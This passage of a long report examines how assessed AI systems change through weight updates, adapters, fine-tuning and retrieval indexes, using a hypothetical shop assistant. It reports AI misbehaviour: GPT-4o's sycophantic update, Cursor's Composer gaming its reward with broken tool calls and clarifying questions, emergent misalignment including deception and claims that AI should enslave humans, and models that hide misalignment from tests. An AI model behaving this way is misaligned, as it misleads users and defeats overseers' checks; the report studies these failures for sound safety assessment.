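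Shajari also allows for a change in the world around an unchanged agent. Test results from calm markets may no longer apply to a trading agent when prices swing, even if its model, tools and strategy stay the same. The shop would have the same problem if most of its customers began writing in Polish. Lists of changes to the system, whether by weights, layers or the seven forms, would not include this kind of change. However, the preprint's evidence is thin, as it comes from one author's tests in simulated trading. Shajari also leaves open the problem of how to detect unknown changes.

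Afdideh and colleagues' classification comes closest to the four dimensions, and its persistence categories are finer. They separate scheduled updates from emergency ones, and learning over a fixed list of tasks from learning with no end point. Those distinctions help a provider that wants to describe changes in advance, since it can describe a schedule but not an open-ended stream. However, they use "scope" to mean how much of the model's structure a change affects, so an adapter has a small scope even if ten million people use it. They have no dimension for the controller. They also leave out filters and human review, though they acknowledge that these may still matter to regulators.

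Ding and colleagues classify the stored items instead of the changes. Two of their six properties, authority and actionability, have no counterpart in the table. Authority is what permits an item to influence an action. Actionability is whether the item serves as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. "Prefers email" and "may have refunds without a receipt" would have identical entries in the memory row, although only the second can cost the shop money.

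Classifying changes by when they happen may be more useful than any of these for tracing a failure. Chen and colleagues divide an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance, and distinguish the stage where a failure appears from the stage where it became possible. The address leak appeared in June, while the assistant was in operation. If the memory feature never kept shoppers' notes separate, the fault dates from April, when the shop switched the feature on, and a test with two accounts that week could have found the fault.

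## What happens when a provider keeps updating the weights?

The shop's provider can also change the assistant by training the licensed model further. The shop has no say in this and may not notice if it uses a model name that the provider redirects to newer versions.

### One update and its side effects

Training changes the weights in small steps. The developer chooses a loss, L, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired one. For each weight, the training software calculates how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L(W). Every weight then moves a little way against its slope:

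> W_new = W − η ∇L(W)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Developers usually average the gradient over a batch of examples and repeat the step many times.

A toy model with two weights shows how a training step can affect cases that the training example wasn't about. The model scores the case for a refund by adding 0.1 if the customer is upset and 0.5 if the customer has a receipt, so an upset customer with a receipt scores 0.6. Staff decide that this customer should score 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope for each weight is −0.4, and a learning rate of 0.5 raises both weights by 0.2. This customer now scores 1, but the score for an upset customer without a receipt has also risen, from 0.1 to 0.3, because both scores include the weight for being upset.

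A language model shares its weights among refunds, virology and Polish grammar. If A is an old task and B a new one, a small step on B changes the loss on A by roughly this much:

> change in L_A ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The product in brackets is positive when lowering the two losses means moving the weights in broadly the same direction. Training on B then improves A as well. When the product is negative, training on B makes A worse. A developer who trains only on B never calculates ∇L_A, so they can't tell from the training procedure that A is getting worse.

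### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the extreme case, in which a network loses much of what it had learned when it trains on something new. Researchers described this in small networks in 1989, and it also happens in language models. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, cites work by Luo and colleagues in which language models lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning went on. Forgetting increased with model size between one and seven billion weights, though these models are all small by current standards. The survey also cites TRACE, a benchmark on which training models on a series of new tasks eroded their general ability, instruction following and safety alignment.

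Sources disagree about whether the loss is permanent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the old knowledge as destroyed and unrecoverable without retraining. But the survey cites experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which part of the loss was "spurious forgetting", meaning the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task. Freezing the bottom layers during training largely prevented this. The experiments are better evidence than the guide's general statement, and they imply that a dangerous skill that seems to disappear after one update may come back after the next.

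The order of training also affects safety. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a finding by Ung and colleagues that a model's safety declines more when task training comes after safety training than when it comes before. This suggests that providers would benefit from putting safety training last in every update. As an explanation, the paper cites Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. If so, a later update can turn a refusal into an answer just by changing the probabilities of those tokens.

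Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites studies in which this happened, and suggests that the problem is a structural property of fine-tuning. The studies don't show that harmless data generally has this effect. Developers can limit forgetting with methods such as replay (mixing old examples into the new training data) and penalties for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. However, researchers have mostly tested whether these methods preserve a model's skills, and less often whether they preserve its safety.

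### How forgetting escapes a test

Comparing a model's total test scores before and after an update can miss questions the model no longer gets right. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right before an update and 810 after it. It may have gained 10 correct answers and lost none, or gained 80 and lost 70. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the individual answers that go from right to wrong, with an adjustment for lucky guesses. If the 70 lost answers were refusals to disclose an address, the update would be a problem for the shop despite the higher total.

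Averaging over training runs can hide losses in a similar way. If one run lowers a model's score by 10 points in mathematics and a second run lowers it by 10 points in law, the average loss is only 5 points in each subject, even though each resulting model lost 10 points in one of them. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports the worst loss within each run as well as the average profile. The worst loss is more useful to a customer, who gets the result of a single run.

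A test also has to cover the behaviour that changes. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of how to teach models new facts with less forgetting, averages the declines on five benchmarks and counts any gain as zero, so that better mathematics can't cancel out worse programming. The benchmarks cover instruction following, knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming, but none tests safety. Even the coverage of ordinary skills is incomplete. Of the 13 earlier studies of forgetting that *CapTrack* (2026) compares, nine covered factual knowledge in some form and only three covered reasoning.

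### Live updates and scheduled releases

Online learning and periodic retraining use the same kind of gradient step. In online learning, each interaction or small batch of interactions can change the model customers are using. In periodic retraining, the provider collects data for a while, trains a candidate on a separate copy of the weights, tests it, and then releases or discards it.

According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), most providers of language models update deployed models by retraining them centrally every few weeks or months, not after each interaction. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, consider reliable continual updating an unsolved problem, which helps explain why most deployed agents store their experience as text without changing their weights.

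Tools for faster updating exist. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a design in which software collects users' reactions, turns them into rewards, and sends new weights to the live service in real time. RLinf suggests trying this first on users who have opted in to experiments.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a well-known early example of a system that went wrong by learning from the public, is poor evidence about live weight updates. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within 16 hours, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a claim from Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", but Tay made many of the offensive posts because users told it to repeat what they wrote. It is not publicly known whether any of its weights changed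 during those hours.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is much better documented. OpenAI had retrained the model in ChatGPT periodically, making five major updates since May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. For each one, staff tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result before release.

The April update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this raises safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

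The explanation lies in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts affects how the finished model behaves. In April, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes intended to use memory better and add fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

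In an invented example of how this can happen, a user announces a plan to quit a job tomorrow, and the model writes a frank answer and a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the frank answer. If the thumbs signal counts for 40% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours the flattering one. The switch happens once the thumbs signal counts for more than a third of the total, even if nobody adds flattering examples to the training data.

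Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, which is a different problem from flattering ordinary users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers who talked to the model, some of whom said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the A/B test had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

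The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (s in the earlier notation) because that was a quick way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old weights (W), which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT users had the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a changed prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o.

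These details come from OpenAI alone, and it presents its account of the causes as provisional. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, simply says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Still, the account contains admissions against OpenAI's interest, and it is convincing on one point: OpenAI did assess this version before release, but the assessment failed because it didn't test the behaviour that had changed.

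OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also admitted that it had communicated poorly. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little information. OpenAI publishes system cards for "big new launches". A customer who had kept the card from GPT-4o's launch would have had no easy way to tell that it now described an older model.

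### Cursor's two-hour and five-hour cycles

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, also trains on users' reactions but releases new versions far more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the first of the company's two systems, Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept or ignore Tab's suggestions, and training turns those choices into rewards.

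In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

> 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward therefore stays silent when acceptance is less likely than that. The training step uses a policy gradient, where π(a | s, W) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s (here the state of the code, not the system prompt), and R is the reward:

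> ∇J(W) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, W) · R(s, a) ]

J is the average reward, and E means an average over situations and actions. Each update moves the weights in the direction of this gradient to raise J, so actions that earned a high reward become more probable.

The formula holds only if the actions came from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to collect fresh data. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The post describes no test, for safety or anything else, between training a version and releasing it.

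Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs evaluations to check for significant regressions, and releases the version if the results are good. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A Cursor page on the newer Composer 2.5 still describes releasing improved versions several times a day.

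Cursor tests Composer before each release, but the only test Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, Cursor's own coding benchmark, and they mention no safety evaluation. They describe two cases in which training went wrong. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail. Discarding those examples had the same effect as the zero reward Tab got for staying silent, but here it created a loophole. In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

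Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users complain when an agent doesn't do its job. That is plausible for a coding agent that stops writing code, but much less so for GPT-4o, because early users liked the flattering version and their thumbs-up clicks probably helped produce it. Users are also unlikely to complain about a failure they can't see, such as a security hole in code that works.

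### When updates outpace assessment

A safety assessment rests on the premise that customers use what the assessors tested. A provider that periodically retrains its model can satisfy this premise, but it has to test each version and say which version each result came from. The danger is that it reuses old results without saying so. For example, it might rerun its coding tests in June, copy the privacy results from January, and publish both under the June date, even though the privacy results are about different weights. The provider could still use the January results if it gave a reason why the update shouldn't have affected privacy, but such reasons are hard to find because retraining can cause a model to forget behavior it learned earlier.

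In pure online learning there is no version to test before release. An assessor could test a copy of the weights from noon, but by one o'clock customers would be using different ones. The assessor can still examine which data the training process accepts, how large an update it allows, and how fast staff can restore an old copy. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show how the current weights behave.

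Whether frequent releases are closer to one or the other depends on how the time between versions compares with the time an assessment takes. As a rough measure, in the GPT-4o case OpenAI took about three days from the start of the rollout to recognise the problem, even with its enormous number of users.

| System | Time between versions | New versions in three days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2024–25 | About ten weeks on average | At most one |
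| Composer, 2026 | As little as 5 hours | Up to 14 |
| Tab, 2025 | 1.5 to 2 hours | 36 to 48 |

At Composer's fastest rate of one update every five hours, a problem that took three days to recognise would be found about 14 versions after it began. Staff would then have to work out which update caused it and whether later ones had made it better or worse. Updating this often also leaves less time for testing before release. Automated tests can fit into a five-hour cycle, but the expert testers who noticed something odd about GPT-4o needed far more time with the model than that.

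For a general chatbot, the two regimes become hard to tell apart when new versions arrive every few days or faster. With weekly releases, a provider can still run expert tests and see how one version does in use before replacing it. With daily releases, it can do little of either. With releases every few hours, it can run only automated tests, and if releases come faster than those tests can finish, the process is effectively online learning. This estimate rests mainly on one incident, and the limit will vary. A narrow tool with a good automated test could safely change more often, while detecting a rare harm may take so many test runs that even a week is too short.

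Small losses can also add up over frequent releases. Jackson and colleagues describe their check as a guard against a version that is worse than the previous one. Suppose such a check can't detect a drop of less than half a point. One release every five hours is about 34 a week, so a model could in theory lose almost 17 points in that time without failing a comparison. Comparing each candidate with a fixed, fully assessed version would reveal the decline, at least in what the tests measure.

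A provider could keep frequently updated weights away from customers who depend on an assessment. Cursor's method needs some live users for each new version, but not all of them. Following RLinf's suggestion, the provider could give the newest weights to people who have opted in and move everyone else to a new version only after a full assessment. The shop would then stay on the slower schedule and get a new report with each update.

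## Does a base model's assessment cover adapters and customer fine-tunes?

A shop that stays on one dated snapshot can still end up with different weights if it pays someone to train the model further. The shop's contractor did this in May and attached the result as an adapter. The developer's safety report is about the base model, which is the model as the developer released it, and the developer may never have seen the contractor's work.

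### How a LoRA adapter works

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, so every customised version is a complete new copy. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, each copy took up 350 GB. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less storage and has become a common way to make adapters.

A language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. In each layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a matrix W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

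> output = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the adapter has rank 8. A then has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so multiplying x by A condenses 4,096 numbers into 8. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, so multiplying those 8 numbers by B expands them into 4,096. Every entry in B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training then adjusts only A and B.

> Weights in W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
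>
> Weights in A and B: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

The adapter is therefore about 0.4% the size of the matrix it modifies. In one of Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 set-ups, which adapted only some of the matrices, the adapter took up 35 MB. A hundred customised versions would take up about 354 GB in total, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

An adapter this small can still change the model's behaviour considerably. The product BA is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix that can alter every number in W, although it responds to only eight independent patterns in the input. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to teach GPT-3 a new task.

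### One server, many adapters

An operator can merge an adapter into the model by computing W + BA once and storing the result. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but its file no longer has the hash that the assessors recorded. The operator can later subtract BA to recover W. Rounding may make the recovered weights differ slightly from the originals, so it is safer to keep a copy of the original file.

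The server can instead keep the adapter separate. It holds one copy of W, computes Wx for a whole batch of requests, and adds BAx from each request's own adapter. Two customers whose messages arrive together can then get answers from different weights. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters from one machine. The web application in *LoRA Land* (2024) offered 25 fine-tuned versions of a small model on one graphics processor, loading each adapter when a request for it arrived. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), cloud providers now run hundreds of adapters on a cluster of such servers.

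On these servers, the hash of the base weights is the same for every customer. To know which weights produced a reply, the shop also has to record the adapter's hash and check that the server attached the right adapter. This isn't enough if the software chooses adapters itself. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a system that selects 20 adapters for each input and merges them, giving the most relevant ones the most influence. Such a system could use different weights for two messages from the same shopper, so an assessor would have to test the selection method as well as the adapters.

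### When sound adapters interfere

Suppose the shop has one adapter for refund rules and another for a friendly tone. Stacking them gives W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. The combined model's behaviour is hard to predict, because the contractor trained each adapter to work with W alone.

*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) tested whether adapters that pass separate audits are safe to merge, using four adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. After the researchers audited each adapter and merged all four one after another, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. Accuracy on a harder mathematics test hardly changed. When the researchers included a defective adapter, the drop on GSM8K roughly doubled to 21.7 points. The audit was therefore worth doing, but passing it did not make the adapters safe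 to combine.

Other ways of merging did less damage, and two of them kept the GSM8K score within a standard error of the unmerged model's. *LoRA on the Go* argues that giving irrelevant adapters almost no weight should limit interference. These results are about skills, but *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that safety can also fail when adapters that are harmless separately are combined. *Compress then Merge* (2026) warns that merging makes it harder to trace a behaviour to the adapter or data it came from. An assessor therefore needs to test the combination customers will use, and keep the separate adapter files in case the combination fails.

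### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

A single adapter can also weaken the safety of the model it modifies. The best-known evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

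| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Each comparison used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so the prompt can't explain the rise. The damage varied by category, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones. In further tests on Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the results worse. Nobody in these experiments was trying to remove the model's safeguards, though people can also fine-tune a model for that purpose.

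*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations besides the weakness in an answer's first few tokens. Safety training may depend on a small share of the weights, and fine-tuning may pull a model back towards what it learned in its much longer original training. None of these explanations requires the fine-tuning data to be harmful.

Both models are now old, and the newer evidence is mixed. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models that take speech as input on four harmless datasets, then tested them on two safety benchmarks. The success rate of harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. However, the researchers had filtered the harmless recordings with a proximity measure, so a customer's ordinary recordings might do less damage.

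Text models held up much better in a test by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), reported in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models, some of them recent, on harmful datasets and on matched controls, which had the same prompts but good answers. Training on the controls caused almost no increase in bad behaviour. Unlike the 2023 experiment, this test used deliberately well-behaved answers for its controls and trained adapters instead of all the weights. But it shows that fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a model's safety. The shop can't apply the 2023 percentages to its own assistant or assume, without testing the result, that polite, accurate support tickets are safe to train on.

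### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is a different problem, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. Researchers first described it in a preprint in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

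Control models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did those trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters more than the code.

The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Such a model could therefore do well on a test like the 330 harmful instructions from 2023, even though it gives dangerous advice in answer to innocent questions. Misalignment increased when the researchers asked for answers as Python code, which is closer to the training data, and it appeared in some models that had shown none before.

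### How much it varies between models

In Betley and colleagues' tests, the rate rose to about 50% for GPT-4.1 and was close to zero for weaker models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code also lowered alignment scores in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. Other kinds of data have the same effect. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misaligned rate from 0% to 40.7% in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

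These rates come from different datasets and tests, so they make a poor ranking. Domingues and colleagues offer a better comparison, because they trained all eight of their models on the same 13 harmful datasets with one recipe. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and left out items on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after it, their measure is

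> shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now always shows the behaviour.

| Model | Average shift | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
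| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Model size doesn't explain why some models changed more than others. The two newest models changed least on average, but Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive. The base models already scored between 46% and 70% on the deception test, so the shifts have to be read against those starting scores. For a model that started at 60%, a shift of 0.425 would mean a rise of 17 percentage points, to 77%.

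Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual architecture, barely changed. This may be because the adapters changed its attention (the part that relates each token to the others) in only 16 of 64 layers. Another fine-tuning method might affect the model more.

An assessor who asked only the usual eight questions would also have missed some changes. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. Fine-tuning on bad mathematics answers also produced none, but deception rose by 0.31.

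### How solid is the evidence?

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied. A few good examples at first seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, but after the researchers adjusted the data, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. The researchers suspect that part of the effect comes from surface features of the datasets and tests.

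Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They also used language models as judges. Their most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, lost almost seven points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may just be mistakes.

Evidence from inside the models suggests that the effect is more than a fault of the tests. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity and blocked them during fine-tuning. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. The tendency seems to have already been present in the base model.

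Most of the studies used data that was at least partly synthetic and had consistently bad answers. Betley and colleagues cite work in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. A few wrong replies among the shop's thousands of support tickets are therefore less worrying than a dataset in which staff routinely misled customers. But that threshold comes from one kind of data and may be lower for others.

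### The case for relying on the base assessment

A developer can fine-tune its own model before release and test the result, as Anthropic did with the helpful-only variant described earlier. If a variant that never refuses still can't help with a novel weapon, the developer has some evidence about customers' versions that refuse less often. That evidence doesn't cover versions that customers train on new technical data, because fine-tuning can add knowledge as well as remove refusals.

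Tests on the base model may also help predict what fine-tuning will do. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterwards. With more such work, a developer might be able to warn customers which behaviours are fragile. But a prediction for known datasets is much weaker than a guarantee for any dataset a customer might use.

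Customers who fine-tune through the developer's own service have to upload their data, so the developer can screen it, as OpenAI already did for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. In tests by Qi and colleagues, three screening tools of the time each flagged at most 27% of 100 plainly harmful answers, whereas GPT-4 classified all of them as harmful, so better screening was possible. But screening can't solve the problem of harmless data, which contains nothing to flag, and it requires the developer to inspect customer records that may be confidential.

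A service can also add safety examples to whatever the customer uploads. Qi and colleagues found that adding 500 such examples when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca cut the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%. All three rates were far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. The developer can limit which models customers may fine-tune, too. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 is the largest frontier model that OpenAI's public fine-tuning service offers.

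Finally, the developer can keep its filters around the fine-tuned model. An adapter changes W but not g, so a filter that blocks card numbers will still block them. A filter that classifies text by meaning may not work as well as before, because its makers measured its error rate on the base model's answers. If the model gives a misaligned answer to a harmless question, the filter on its replies has to catch it, because a filter on users' messages won't.

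### The case against

All these controls have to work for data that the developer hasn't seen, and Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to bound the effects of fine-tuning in advance. They add that a model's capabilities may stay the same while its propensities, and therefore its risks, change. If a contractor reports that the adapted assistant scores as well as before on product knowledge, that doesn't show whether it is as honest as before.

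The developer could respond by covering only some fine-tunes. For example, it might approve one training recipe, a maximum adapter rank and certain kinds of data, then test many examples of each. Domingues and colleagues' controls suggest this could work for some models. But the approval would have to exclude merging, since the four separately audited adapters interfered with each other. A limit on rank alone would be of little use, because studies cited by Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter.

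For models with open weights, the developer can't enforce such limits. Anyone who downloads the model can train it on any data, attach adapters from several sources and remove the filters without telling the developer. The developer can publish tests of typical fine-tunes, which would help careful customers choose a model, but it can't claim that those tests cover every version in use.

### Which claims carry over, and who can retest

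The January report is still accurate about the base model after the May adapter. Its claims about an unchanged filter can carry over to the adapted model where the filter applies a fixed rule, such as blocking card numbers. A claim that the model lacks some dangerous ability can carry over if the developer tested variants without refusals and the new data doesn't teach that ability. Claims about refusals, honesty or keeping customers' details private should not carry over without new tests, because fine-tuning has unintentionally changed these kinds of behaviour.

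The retest should compare the assistant with and without the adapter, using the same questions and system prompt. The shop should include innocent questions on unrelated subjects as well as harmful requests, and ask for answers in the formats the assistant normally uses. An assistant that passes may still be misaligned. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempts to repair emergent misalignment only hid it, so the models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the context resembled their training.

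The information needed for these tests is spread over several parties.

| Needed for the retest | Fine-tune through the developer's service | Adapter for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter's training data | Contractor and developer | Contractor |
| The base weights | Developer | Anyone |
| The original test questions and detailed results | Developer, unless published | Developer, unless published |
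| The list of adapters attached or merged | Developer and shop | Whoever runs the server |
| The filters and system prompt | Developer and shop | Shop |
| Examples of real customer messages | Shop | Shop |

The shop knows how customers use the assistant but may not have the developer's original tests, and the developer doesn't know which mistakes would matter most to the shop. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by compliance practitioners, lists poor transparency from vendors among the common problems of firms that modify AI. One IT company it describes struggled to make sure that OpenAI supplied the required documentation. The law may not require anyone to solve these problems for a small adapter, since the EU's indicative threshold for treating the modifier as a new provider is a third of the original training compute.

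The shop has more influence over its contractor. Before attaching the adapter, it can require the contractor to hand over the training data, the exact name of the base model, the training settings and the separate adapter file. Another tester could then repeat the training, or remove the adapter and compare the assistant's behavior with and without it. If the contractor delivers only a merged model and deletes the rest, the shop can still test how the assistant behaves, but finding out why will be much harder.

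## Do new documents in a retrieval index change the system?

In March, the shop's staff loaded the returns policy and old support tickets into the retrieval index. This did not change the model's weights, but the documents can still reverse the system's answer to a question.

### How a passage reaches the model

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave it that name. It has five steps:

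1. Software splits every document into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words.
2. An embedding model, which is a separate neural network, turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, and ranks the passages by their similarity to it. A common score multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.
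4. The system copies the *k* highest-ranking passages into the model's input, next to the question.
5. The model generates an answer.

The first two steps happen in advance and produce the index. In the earlier notation, the answer depends on the retrieved text r, which in turn depends on the user's question u and on the index I at time τ (t already stands for tools):

> r = top_k(u, I_τ)

A model with unchanged weights can therefore answer the same question differently in February and April, even if the decoder always picks the most likely token.

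### A refund answer that reverses

Suppose a customer asks whether she can return headphones that she opened 20 days ago. The shop takes most items back within 30 days, but for hygiene reasons it doesn't accept opened headphones. The assistant inserts three passages. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but in this example the question's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for the hygiene exception is (0.96, 0.28). The exception's score is

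> 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80

which puts it in third place. The staff then upload a ticket about a customer who returned *unopened* headphones after 20 days.

| Passage | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ticket: refund for unopened headphones after 20 days | 0.96 | – | 1 |
| General rule: 30 days for most items | 0.94 | 1 | 2 |
| How to post a return | 0.88 | 2 | 3 |
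| Exception: no returns of opened headphones | 0.80 | 3 | 4 |
| Warranty terms | 0.60 | 4 | 5 |

Before the upload, the model has the exception in its input and answers no. Afterwards, it has the general rule and a similar-looking refund instead, and it answers yes. The weights file has the same hash as before. Every document in the store is accurate and the exception is still there, but the system no longer retrieves it for this question.

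Lewis and colleagues showed the same dependence on a larger scale. They built one index from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a 2018 copy, then asked the same model about 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates. With the matching index, the model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the indexes swapped, it correctly named 12% and 4%. They presented this as an advantage, because an operator can update the information the system uses without retraining it.

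### Other parts that can change

The shop could get the same reversal without adding a document:

- A new splitting rule might separate a rule from its exception, so that the system retrieves one without the other.
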